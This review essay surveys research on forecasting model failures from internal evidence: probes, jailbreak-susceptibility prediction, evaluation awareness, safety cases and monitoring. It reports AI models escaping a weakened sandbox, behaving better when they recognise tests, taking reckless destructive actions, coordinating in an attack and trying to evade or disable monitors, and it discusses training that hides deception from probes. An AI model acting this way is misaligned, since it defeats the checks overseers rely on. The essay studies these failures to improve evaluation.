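Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations. Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods, which appears to mean about 0.14 on the AUC-ROC scale. The large improvements in their table are on the price and name tasks, whose mechanisms researchers understand best. On the four alterations to other tasks, simulation scored at most 0.04 higher than confidence, and sometimes lower.

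Another experiment suggests that simulation helps most when the model is less accurate. Before asking about a city, the researchers showed the model two examples from a single country. With Vietnamese cities as examples, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93 at forecasting its errors. With cities in Suriname, its accuracy was 72%. The best confidence measure fell to 0.739, while simulation stayed at 0.931.

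A common objection to internal monitoring is that probes may fail under distribution shift, and the results for ordinary probes support it. The probe that scored 0.955 on familiar prices scored 0.627 when the currency changed. On reworded versions of the names task, an ordinary probe fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Signals of harm that survive known jailbreaks, such as those Yin and colleagues found, could also fail under a new kind of attack.

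Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable features are those the model actually uses, but their results support counterfactual simulation more strongly than this general claim. The score of an ordinary probe trained on the activations where the model stores the relevant steps still fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency changed. Value probing averaged about 0.75 across the ten alterations, only slightly above the 0.72 for the better simple measures of confidence. Some activations in early layers also strongly affected the answer but forecast errors poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

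The best method requires a good account of the task and many extra runs of the model. The researchers didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama because it would have taken too much computation.

### Forecasting inputs and forecasting models

Huang and colleagues forecast which inputs one model would get right, while Li and colleagues forecast which rule each of many bracket models would follow. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict, even though some attention patterns in the bracket models predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule while working against that rule.

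A sign can be useful for comparing models even if it isn't a cause. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use hair colour to anticipate how a patient will respond, even though dyeing the hair wouldn't change the response. Similarly, an attention pattern can be a reliable sign of a rule if training tends to produce the two together.

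When researchers compare different inputs to the same model, the sign they use to predict failure has to stay reliable as the inputs change. A probe may detect a feature that accompanies right answers on familiar inputs, such as part of the dollar format, and fail when that format disappears. A sign based on a step the model needs for the task is more likely to stay reliable.

The forecasts also come at different times. Counterfactual simulation needs the new input, so a developer can use it to flag a doubtful answer but not to learn beforehand which inputs will cause trouble. Li and colleagues could make their forecast before the model saw any new string, but only because they had designed a task with a few possible rules. Their forecast is closer to what we need to explain why one of two similar systems fails, but nobody can list the possible rules as neatly for a large model in ordinary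 use.

### Models that answer alike

Some forecasts use no internal evidence. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used the similarity between a model's answers and those of models already tested to predict how easy the model would be to jailbreak. Their study covered 82 models from 24 providers and excluded three with incomplete answers from the predictions.

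They sent every model the same $m$ prompts and used another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers. Let $\mu_i$ be a table of these numbers for model $i$, with one row per prompt. The distance between two models is

$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The researchers used these distances to place the models on a map with eight dimensions, and predicted a new model's attack success rate from its position.

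In each of 200 trials, Helm and colleagues built the predictor from 50 models and tested it on the other 29. One goal was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. They measured success with AUPRC, which averages the share of flagged models that belong in that quarter as the method flags more models. Guessing would score about 0.25. Their best-known result is 0.94, using 50 prompts per model instead of the full 2,622.

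Resemblance contributed only a little to that figure, which comes from combining resemblance with the share of the 50 attacks that succeeded. The combination gave 84% of the weight to that share, and adding resemblance reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Resemblance helps much more when testers can run only a few prompts. If a model's true rate is 50%, a five-prompt test will typically be off by about 22 percentage points through chance alone. With five prompts, resemblance had an AUPRC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the direct test. Combining the two gave an average error about 5 points lower than the direct test alone.

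Helm and colleagues also compared resemblance with the Rasch model, a standard method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted success rates better than resemblance alone. A combination of all three methods had the lowest error of the methods that use test prompts, whatever the number of prompts. This is a useful warning for studies of internal mechanisms, because a simple statistical method can match a more elaborate one.

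Surprisingly, harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Resemblance therefore seems to reflect how a model generally answers more than any particular weakness. Resemblance also predicted vulnerability when only the standing instructions differed. Across 100 sets of instructions for one small Gemma model, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, and with 50 prompts the combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of the sets with an AUPRC of 0.86.

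#### Choosing a repair without an explanation

A forecast based on a model's resemblance to other models can also help repair it. Helm and colleagues protected models by adding an example of a refused attack to each prompt. They chose the best example for some models and then tried it on others. An example chosen for the most similar model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for an example chosen for another model from the same provider. When a stricter judge decided which attacks had succeeded, the advantage shrank to about one point.

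However, the repair also cut models' compliance with harmless test prompts from 73% to 41% when each model had its own best examples in place. Knowing which models respond alike helped the researchers choose among existing defences, but it didn't help them find a way to stop harmful answers without losing harmless ones.

The forecasts also concern average vulnerability to attacks from the same collection as the test prompts, so they may not hold for a new kind of attack. Chang and colleagues found that even identically trained models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so two models with similar averages may still have different weaknesses.

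### What a question demands

A model's average score does little to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but using that average as a forecast would give the easiest and hardest problems the same chance of success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues forecast results on individual questions from what each question demands.

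The researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands a question makes, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding of other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top category of 5 or above. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

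A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The forecast is that the model will fail, and the explanation is that the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

Some of the scales separate difficulty from ability. For example, if passing a test requires getting ten simple sums all right, a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time. A scale for the volume of work accounts for this.

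For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a predictor on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a predictor that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives average AUC-ROC, weighted toward more accurate models.

| Questions | Demands | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama |
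|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The fine-tuned Llama predicted success as well as the demand ratings did on familiar tasks but less well on new ones, and the word summaries became useless on new benchmarks. Huang and colleagues' probes had a similar problem, and fewer predictors work on new data than on familiar data. The demand-based predictor took four seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned Llama, though producing the ratings requires a capable language model.

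Its probabilities were more accurate too. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by an average of 0.037, compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned Llama. A company deciding whether to trust a model with a task needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

Reasoning models were harder to forecast. On new benchmarks, the forecasting score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while the score for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning first, fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues think the main problem is that the collection has too few very difficult questions. Today's models are far more capable than o1, so it would need much harder questions to find their limits.

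#### Explaining the task or the system

Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal, but their tests show only that the ratings forecast results. Researchers could test for a cause by rewriting a question to raise one demand while keeping the others the same, then checking whether the model fails as expected.

Demand ratings could also miss the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. Changing a dollar sign to another currency symbol hardly affects how much reasoning a question requires, although it might make the question slightly less typical. The forecast would therefore change little, even though the model became less accurate. Counterfactual simulation detected many of those errors because it examined what the model did with the altered input. But it requires an account of how the model solves the task, while demand ratings can cover thousands of questions for which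 nobody has such an account.

The ratings also don't forecast whether a model will misuse its abilities, because they describe only what it can do. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for propensities, or what a model tends to do. One of the paper's secondary authors argues in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that adding these scales could help with tests of alignment and control, and acknowledges a likely bias in favour of the method. The scales would have to describe which features of a situation make misconduct more likely. The factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied, such as conflicting goals, would be natural candidates.

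### Several explanations for one network

Forecasting may also help with a deeper problem for mechanistic explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered.

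One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, including

$$(A\lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(A\land\lnot B)\lor(\lnot A\land B)$$

The first checks that at least one input is true, but not both. The second checks for each of the two acceptable cases. Both give the right answer for every input, but their intermediate steps differ.

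Méloux and colleagues examined a network with two hidden layers of three units each. Many different parts of the network could reproduce its behaviour perfectly without the rest, and a single part often had several valid interpretations. When they started instead with two candidate algorithms, both passed a swap test perfectly, each at several places in the network. Even a perfect score on this kind of test, which Huang and colleagues used to find their intermediate steps, therefore doesn't prove that a model uses one algorithm and not another.

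One reply is to choose between explanations by how well they forecast. If two candidate locations for a step pass the swap test about equally well, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the model's answers are correct. This isn't possible for XOR because it has only four inputs, which leaves no new ones to forecast. For larger tasks, researchers can look for inputs on which the explanations disagree, such as `())(` for the counting and nesting rules.

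Two explanations that predict the same behaviour on every possible input are equally useful for forecasting. The choice between them may still matter for repairs, because they can predict different results when someone changes part of the network.

A sufficiently flexible search may also find apparent structure almost anywhere. Huang and colleagues, for instance, tried different layers, positions and numbers of directions before choosing the best. A useful control would be to run the same search on an untrained network with random weights. If it finds an equally convincing mechanism there, the result reflects the search more than what the model learned. Successful forecasts on new inputs make a spurious mechanism less likely, since it should be of little help in predicting the trained model's errors.

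These experiments show that the problem exists, but not how serious it is for language models. An explanation might fit in more places in a larger network, but a richer task also provides more ways to rule explanations out.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

The dispute over mechanistic interpretability is partly about what it should achieve. Realists in the philosophy of science hold that a good theory describes things that really exist, while instrumentalists hold that it only has to predict what we observe. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side.

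Li and colleagues are also sceptical of treating ablation, which silences part of a neural network, as the final test. Several accounts of a mechanism often fit the same ablation results, and an account that works in one setting may fail in another. Interventions can also have side effects. For example, the gene-editing method CRISPR can activate the tumour-suppressing gene p53. Cells with a defective p53 response are more likely to survive editing, so experimenters may unknowingly select them and attribute their behaviour to the edit. Ablation could mislead researchers in a similar way if it disturbs other computations.

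Huang and colleagues defend causal analysis on practical grounds. They argue that a feature can reliably predict a model's behavior only if the model uses it, and their results under distribution shift are the best evidence for this. The heads that Li and colleagues studied are a counterexample to the strongest form of the claim, but only for forecasts across models.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants only to predict or control a model can accept several incompatible explanations, provided they work. Understanding the model may require stricter tests that rule most of them out, or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation.

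Developers can use a sign that merely accompanies a failure to decide which model or answer needs more checking. Before changing the model, they need evidence that the change will affect the failure. For either purpose, internal methods are easier to justify when they catch failures that a few dozen well-chosen prompts would miss. Researchers could test this by applying internal and behavioural methods to the same new attacks, with equal computing power, and comparing how well each forecasts which attacks will work on which models.

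## Using internal evidence in evaluations and safety cases

Evaluators can use evidence from inside a model to choose tests, check whether a test result is valid, support a claim that a system is safe, and monitor a system in use. If misleading evidence leads to an unnecessary test, the evaluator loses some time, but if it is used to support a safety claim, a company may release a dangerous system.

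### Choosing what to test

Training a large model produces far more text than people can read. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic used internal features to search that text. An automated pipeline found sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. It then regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged some for attention.

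Using features to flag transcripts for human review requires little trust in the features' labels. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to stories about liars instead, but anyone who reads the flagged transcripts will notice. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence than a flag, because the pipeline can only detect concepts that already have a feature.

Researchers have tested such searches on models they gave a hidden goal. Taylor, a researcher at AISI, writes in a personal comment that researchers can usually find the goal if the model can report it itself, for instance by using white-box methods, which examine a model's internals. Backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears, are usually much harder to find. The leftover circuits that Li and colleagues suspected in their bracket models would be similarly hard to find, because they affected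 the answers only on unfamiliar strings.

### Checking whether a test result is valid

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The size of the problem depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much that changes its behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still act as it always does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude aim at this by asking the model to behave as if the consequences may be real, though they allow it to point out that it seems to be in a test.

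Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, so evaluators can count such remarks. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and only internal evidence could reveal that.

#### Finding the representation

Researchers find a direction for evaluation awareness much as Arditi and colleagues found one for refusal, by comparing a model's activations on prompts from tests with those on natural conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It then steers each model along the direction, which should make the model treat the situation more like a test, or against it, which should do the opposite. Another model judges how often the answers mention a test. The paper also examines four versions of Olmo 3 from successive stages of training, which could show when evaluation awareness develops.

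However, test prompts often look different from ordinary ones. If most of them are multiple-choice questions, the direction may detect that format rather than evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore varies a prompt's format separately from its intent and checks whether probes still work when the format changes. Across the paper's experiments, only one pair of measures was significantly correlated, so a model that seems highly aware in one experiment may not seem so in another, and a single score for evaluation awareness can mislead.

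The same paper steered Llama 3.1 8B along such a direction at three layers. This changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while steering along random directions did not. Steering along the chosen direction also made the model worse at telling tests from real use, as expected if the direction represents that distinction. The model's accuracy on general tasks fell modestly, so evaluators who use this method need to check whether a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of being tested or from a slight loss of general ability.

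#### Suppressing it and repeating the test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an early use of this method by a developer evaluating its own model. Anthropic studied how the model's internal representations changed during training, then inhibited the ones related to evaluation awareness. With these inhibited, it repeated audits that run over several turns of conversation and tests using honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

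Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that inhibition led to modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to take part in misuse than the ordinary tests suggested. Or it may recognise harmful requests partly by suspecting that they are tests, in which case it would suspect real ones too and the ordinary tests were fair.

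As thezvi remarks, it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same representation on harmful requests from real users. If it is about as active there as in the tests, suppressing it removes a protection the model has in ordinary use. If it is mostly inactive, the model with the representation suppressed is the better guide to real behaviour.

The small effects elsewhere are also hard to interpret. According to thezvi, inhibition reduced how often Opus 4.6 wrote that it was being tested but had less effect on its unstated awareness. If a model's behaviour stays the same after inhibition, the behaviour may not depend on whether the model is being tested, or the model may still have some awareness of the test.

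Even counting how often models recognise tests has proved difficult. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that the model stated its suspicions more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic concluded that they were wrong.

#### The figures for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

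Anthropic also measured the models' internal awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from its automated audits, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this seemed to shape a particular choice. cheema quotes the card's figures of 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. The table compares three models' scores with their behaviour in another test, in which Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping.

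| Model | Audits in which awareness seemed to shape a choice | Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The table shows that sandbox escapes fell by more than five-sixths between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, while measured awareness of being tested hardly changed. This is little evidence that newer models stay inside the sandbox because they recognise the test. But the awareness scores come from the audits, and the sandbox scenarios may look more like tests than the audits do. Repeating the sandbox scenarios with awareness suppressed would be a more direct check.

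The main complaint in cheema's article is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, in either direction or size. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let $r$ be the rate of misbehaviour across all audits, $w$ the share of audits in which awareness shaped a choice, and $u$ the rate in the remaining audits. Even if the model never misbehaved when it was aware, $r$ would be $(1-w)u$, so

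$$u\le\frac{r}{1-w}$$

With $w=0.43$, the rate without awareness is at most 1.75 times the observed rate. For example, if a model misbehaved in 1% of audits, its rate without awareness would be at most 1.75%.

That correction assumes that the two groups of audits are otherwise alike, but they may differ, because the scenarios that tempt a model most may also look the most artificial. In the worst case, the model would have misbehaved in every audit where awareness shaped its choice, and the true figure would be 44%. Awareness could also make a model behave worse, if the model concludes that nothing is real and its actions can't hurt anyone. The 43% alone is compatible with all of these possibilities.

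More realistic tests would avoid some of these problems. Testers have built at least one simulated workplace so realistic that the tested models couldn't reliably tell its records from those of real use. But such simulations will become harder to build as models get better at noticing small inconsistencies. Anthropic relies on several methods for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that the company also monitors training, reviews transcripts of internal use and has outside organisations test the model.

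### Supporting a claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Its writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see which evidence supports which claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and examines how it should apply to advanced AI.

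Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this form. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely, and it has four supports:

- experience with earlier Claude models
- experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment
- an examination of the training that these particular models received
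- the alignment assessment, which combines behavioural tests with interpretability

Anthropic therefore gives internal evidence a supporting role in one of four lines of argument. From any one line, it concludes at most that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but from all four together it concludes that it is "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the lines are independent. Suppose each piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four independent pieces then multiply the odds that the model is sound by $4^4=256$. If all four would look good for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever someone is watching, they may multiply the odds by little more than 4. A safety case should therefore explain why its lines of argument wouldn't fail together.

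thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's updated safety case for Mythos 5.2 describes only what has changed since the previous argument. The new model's greater capabilities weakened the support from the alignment assessment, which in turn weakened the third claim. The fourth claim, about misalignment that appears only in some contexts, also became weaker. Anthropic kept its conclusions because it considered them overdetermined, meaning the remaining evidence was enough to support them.

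That may be correct, and thezvi mostly agrees with the result. But describing only the changes could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being convincing, because each new model weakens it only a little. Anthropic's rating of the overall risk from misalignment has already risen, from "very low" for Opus 4.8 to "low" by September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. A safety case would be easier to judge if it stated in advance how weak each support could become before the conclusion had to change. thezvi asks a similar question about Anthropic's thresholds for biological and cyber risks, namely which results would have led the company to decide differently.

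Internal evidence can also count against a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. If that is right, clearer rules alone may not prevent such actions, because the problem isn't simply that the model misunderstands what the rules allow. But this conclusion depends on what the relevant features represent. Peiris's objection to the emotion directions also applies here, since a feature for transgression may be active because the situation involves a rule, whether or not the model treats its action as a violation.

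### Watching a system in use

A monitor for a deployed model has to examine every conversation, so it must use little compute. Probes suit this task because they reuse activations the model has already computed. A linear probe on a layer with 5,000 dimensions needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a large model performs billions to produce that token.

Taylor, citing Kramár and colleagues (2026), reports that developers are starting to use simple white-box methods such as linear probes in some products. More advanced white-box methods remain experimental, and AISI doesn't consider them mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

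When misuse is uncommon, an alarm from even an accurate probe is rarely enough to justify action by itself. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 99% of dangerous conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million conversations, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A developer could still use it to choose which 1% of conversations to send to a slower, more expensive check.

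Such a probe also has to work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary probe for wrong answers became much less accurate when prices changed currency. A user who knows about a monitor can also look for inputs that it misclassifies. OpenAI has tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents tried to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

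UK AISI lists three places to look besides activations: a model's written reasoning, its external actions, and its communication with other AI systems. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents coordinated through a shared message board. A monitor that examined each agent separately could have detected an agent breaking a rule but missed that hundreds were doing so together.

### What outside evaluators need to see

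OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, if the risk is that they could get around oversight. Covering internal models is important because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, and most of the agents ran on a model the company had not released.

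Outside evaluators can't verify internal evidence through an ordinary product, which shows them only inputs and outputs. Each method needs a different kind of access:

| What the evaluator wants to do | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Read stated suspicion of a test | The model's full written reasoning |
| Run a probe | Activations |
| Suppress a representation and repeat a test | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
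| Check whether a safeguard survives further training | The ability to fine-tune the model |
| Find out which part of training caused a behaviour | Training records, and ideally retrained copies |

A developer could do all of this without handing over the weights by running the evaluator's code on its own computers and returning the results. The evaluator would then have to trust that the developer had run the code correctly on the right model.

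Outsiders test some models before release. AISI, METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Mythos 5.2. But according to thezvi, METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and seemed able to run relatively few tests. Differences between versions matter especially for internal evidence, because a direction or head that explains one version may work differently after more training. Even Wijk and colleagues, who saw far more than outsiders usually do, had no access to evidence from training. Business Standard reports that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models.

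### Two models with the same score

A hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows what an evaluator would need before preferring one model over another on internal evidence. A company must choose between two coding agents, A and B. Both were tested on the same 1,000 tasks, and each cheated on 20 of them. The evaluator suspects that A behaves well mainly because it recognises tests.

She first writes down a testable hypothesis that A becomes less likely to cheat when its direction for test recognition is active, and that B also has such a direction but it doesn't affect whether B cheats. She then carries out the following steps and records how often each model cheats.

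| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Same test, test recognition suppressed | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Same test, random direction of the same size | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Forecast for 1,000 new, more realistic tasks | 6–12% | Under 4% |
| Result on those tasks | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Same test after further training, recognition suppressed | 9.5% | 7.0% |

Suppressing test recognition changed A's behaviour much more than B's, and a random change of the same size had almost no effect, which supports the mechanism. She kept the suppressed activations within the range they take on ordinary inputs, to avoid the problem that Che and Li found with strong steering. She also confirmed that both models could still solve about as many tasks honestly as before.

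The forecast is more convincing because she made it before running the new tasks. If she had seen the results first, she could have chosen a layer and a strength of suppression that happened to fit them. The forecast also ruled out A cheating on 3% of the realistic tasks, a result that would have shown her account of A to be wrong, however well it explained the first test.

She still has to compare her method with a simpler one. Without looking inside either model, she could have run 50 realistic tasks on each. If A's true cheating rate is 8% and B's is 2.5%, A would cheat more often than B in about 85% of such trials. For this choice, she would have learned nearly as much from those tasks as from the internal analysis, with much less work. The internal analysis becomes worth the effort when realistic tasks aren't available, for example because the models recognise every simulation or because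 the situation is too dangerous to stage.

The last row limits what she can recommend. The company plans to fine-tune whichever model it buys on its own code, so she gave both models similar training and repeated the suppression test. B now cheated almost as often as A. Her evidence supports choosing B if it is used as delivered, but gives only a weak reason to choose it if the company fine-tunes it. The company could look for a way to fine-tune B that preserves its behaviour, but she would have to test the result again.

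### Cost and secrecy

An evaluation like this takes time, and developers release models quickly. The card for Opus 5.5 and the release announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) were only seven weeks apart. The part of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models is almost 70 pages long. Few companies have the staff to produce such an argument, and most outsiders don't have time to check it. Some methods, such as Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation, are also expensive to run.

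Developers have reasons to keep internal evidence secret. Publishing the exact direction a monitor reads would help attackers evade it, and details of training are commercially valuable. But readers then have to accept claims they can't check. For example, cheema argues that Anthropic has published how often a model recognises tests but not how this affects its behaviour. Without knowing the effect, readers can't tell whether to trust the test results more or less.

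### False assurance

People or other models have to interpret internal evidence, even though it can seem more objective than behaviour because it comes from measurements of the network itself. Several explanations may fit the same measurements, as Méloux and colleagues showed. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that many of the evaluators in that card belong to the same family of models as Opus 4.8. Their agreement may reflect assumptions they share with it. The article also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that some of its conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic's August report acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

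Evidence that is sound today may also become unsound without anyone noticing. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for AISI, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to identify more than 20 ways oversight could degrade. For example, models might reason in their internal states instead of in text, store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their weights between uses. Experts disagree about how likely some of these changes are. If models stopped reasoning in text, evaluators would depend much more on white-box methods, which Taylor and colleagues don't think are ready to make up for the loss.

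Probes face a related problem called representational drift, in which further training changes how a model represents a concept. Suppose a probe detects deception along the direction $(1,0)$, and later training moves the concept to $(0.6,0.8)$. The probe will pick up only 60% of the original signal. If its alarm threshold is 80% of that signal, the alarm won't go off, even though the model represents deception as strongly as before. Taylor recommends measuring this drift. AISI also wants developers to state which properties of a model their safety arguments depend on and to forecast whether those properties will last.

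### Training against the measurement

If a probe detects deception, a developer may be tempted to train the model until the probe no longer detects it. The model could become honest, or it could represent deception in a way the probe can't read. Soligo and colleagues had a similar worry about signs of distress. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview discusses the general danger as "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

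How far a clean probe reading can be trusted depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs produce a model with a hidden flaw, and a probe catches 90 of these models with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are flawed, or 1.1%. Suppose the developer instead trains each of the 90 until the probe reads clean, which repairs half of them but only hides the flaw in the rest. All 1,000 models then pass, and 55 of them are flawed, or 5.5%. A model that passes is now five times as likely to be flawed, although its probe reading looks the same.

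Discarding a finished model is very expensive, so developers will often prefer to repair it. They can limit the damage to their evidence by keeping some measurements out of training. AISI advises developers to hold out their most informative and fragile sources of evidence, and to choose ones that wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the sources they train against. A second probe for the same concept at the next layer would probably be a poor choice, because training that hides the concept from one probe is likely to hide it from the other. A realistic behavioural test that the developer has never used in training would be more independent. Developers would also need to record which measurements influenced training, including any that researchers consulted informally when choosing which version of a model to keep.
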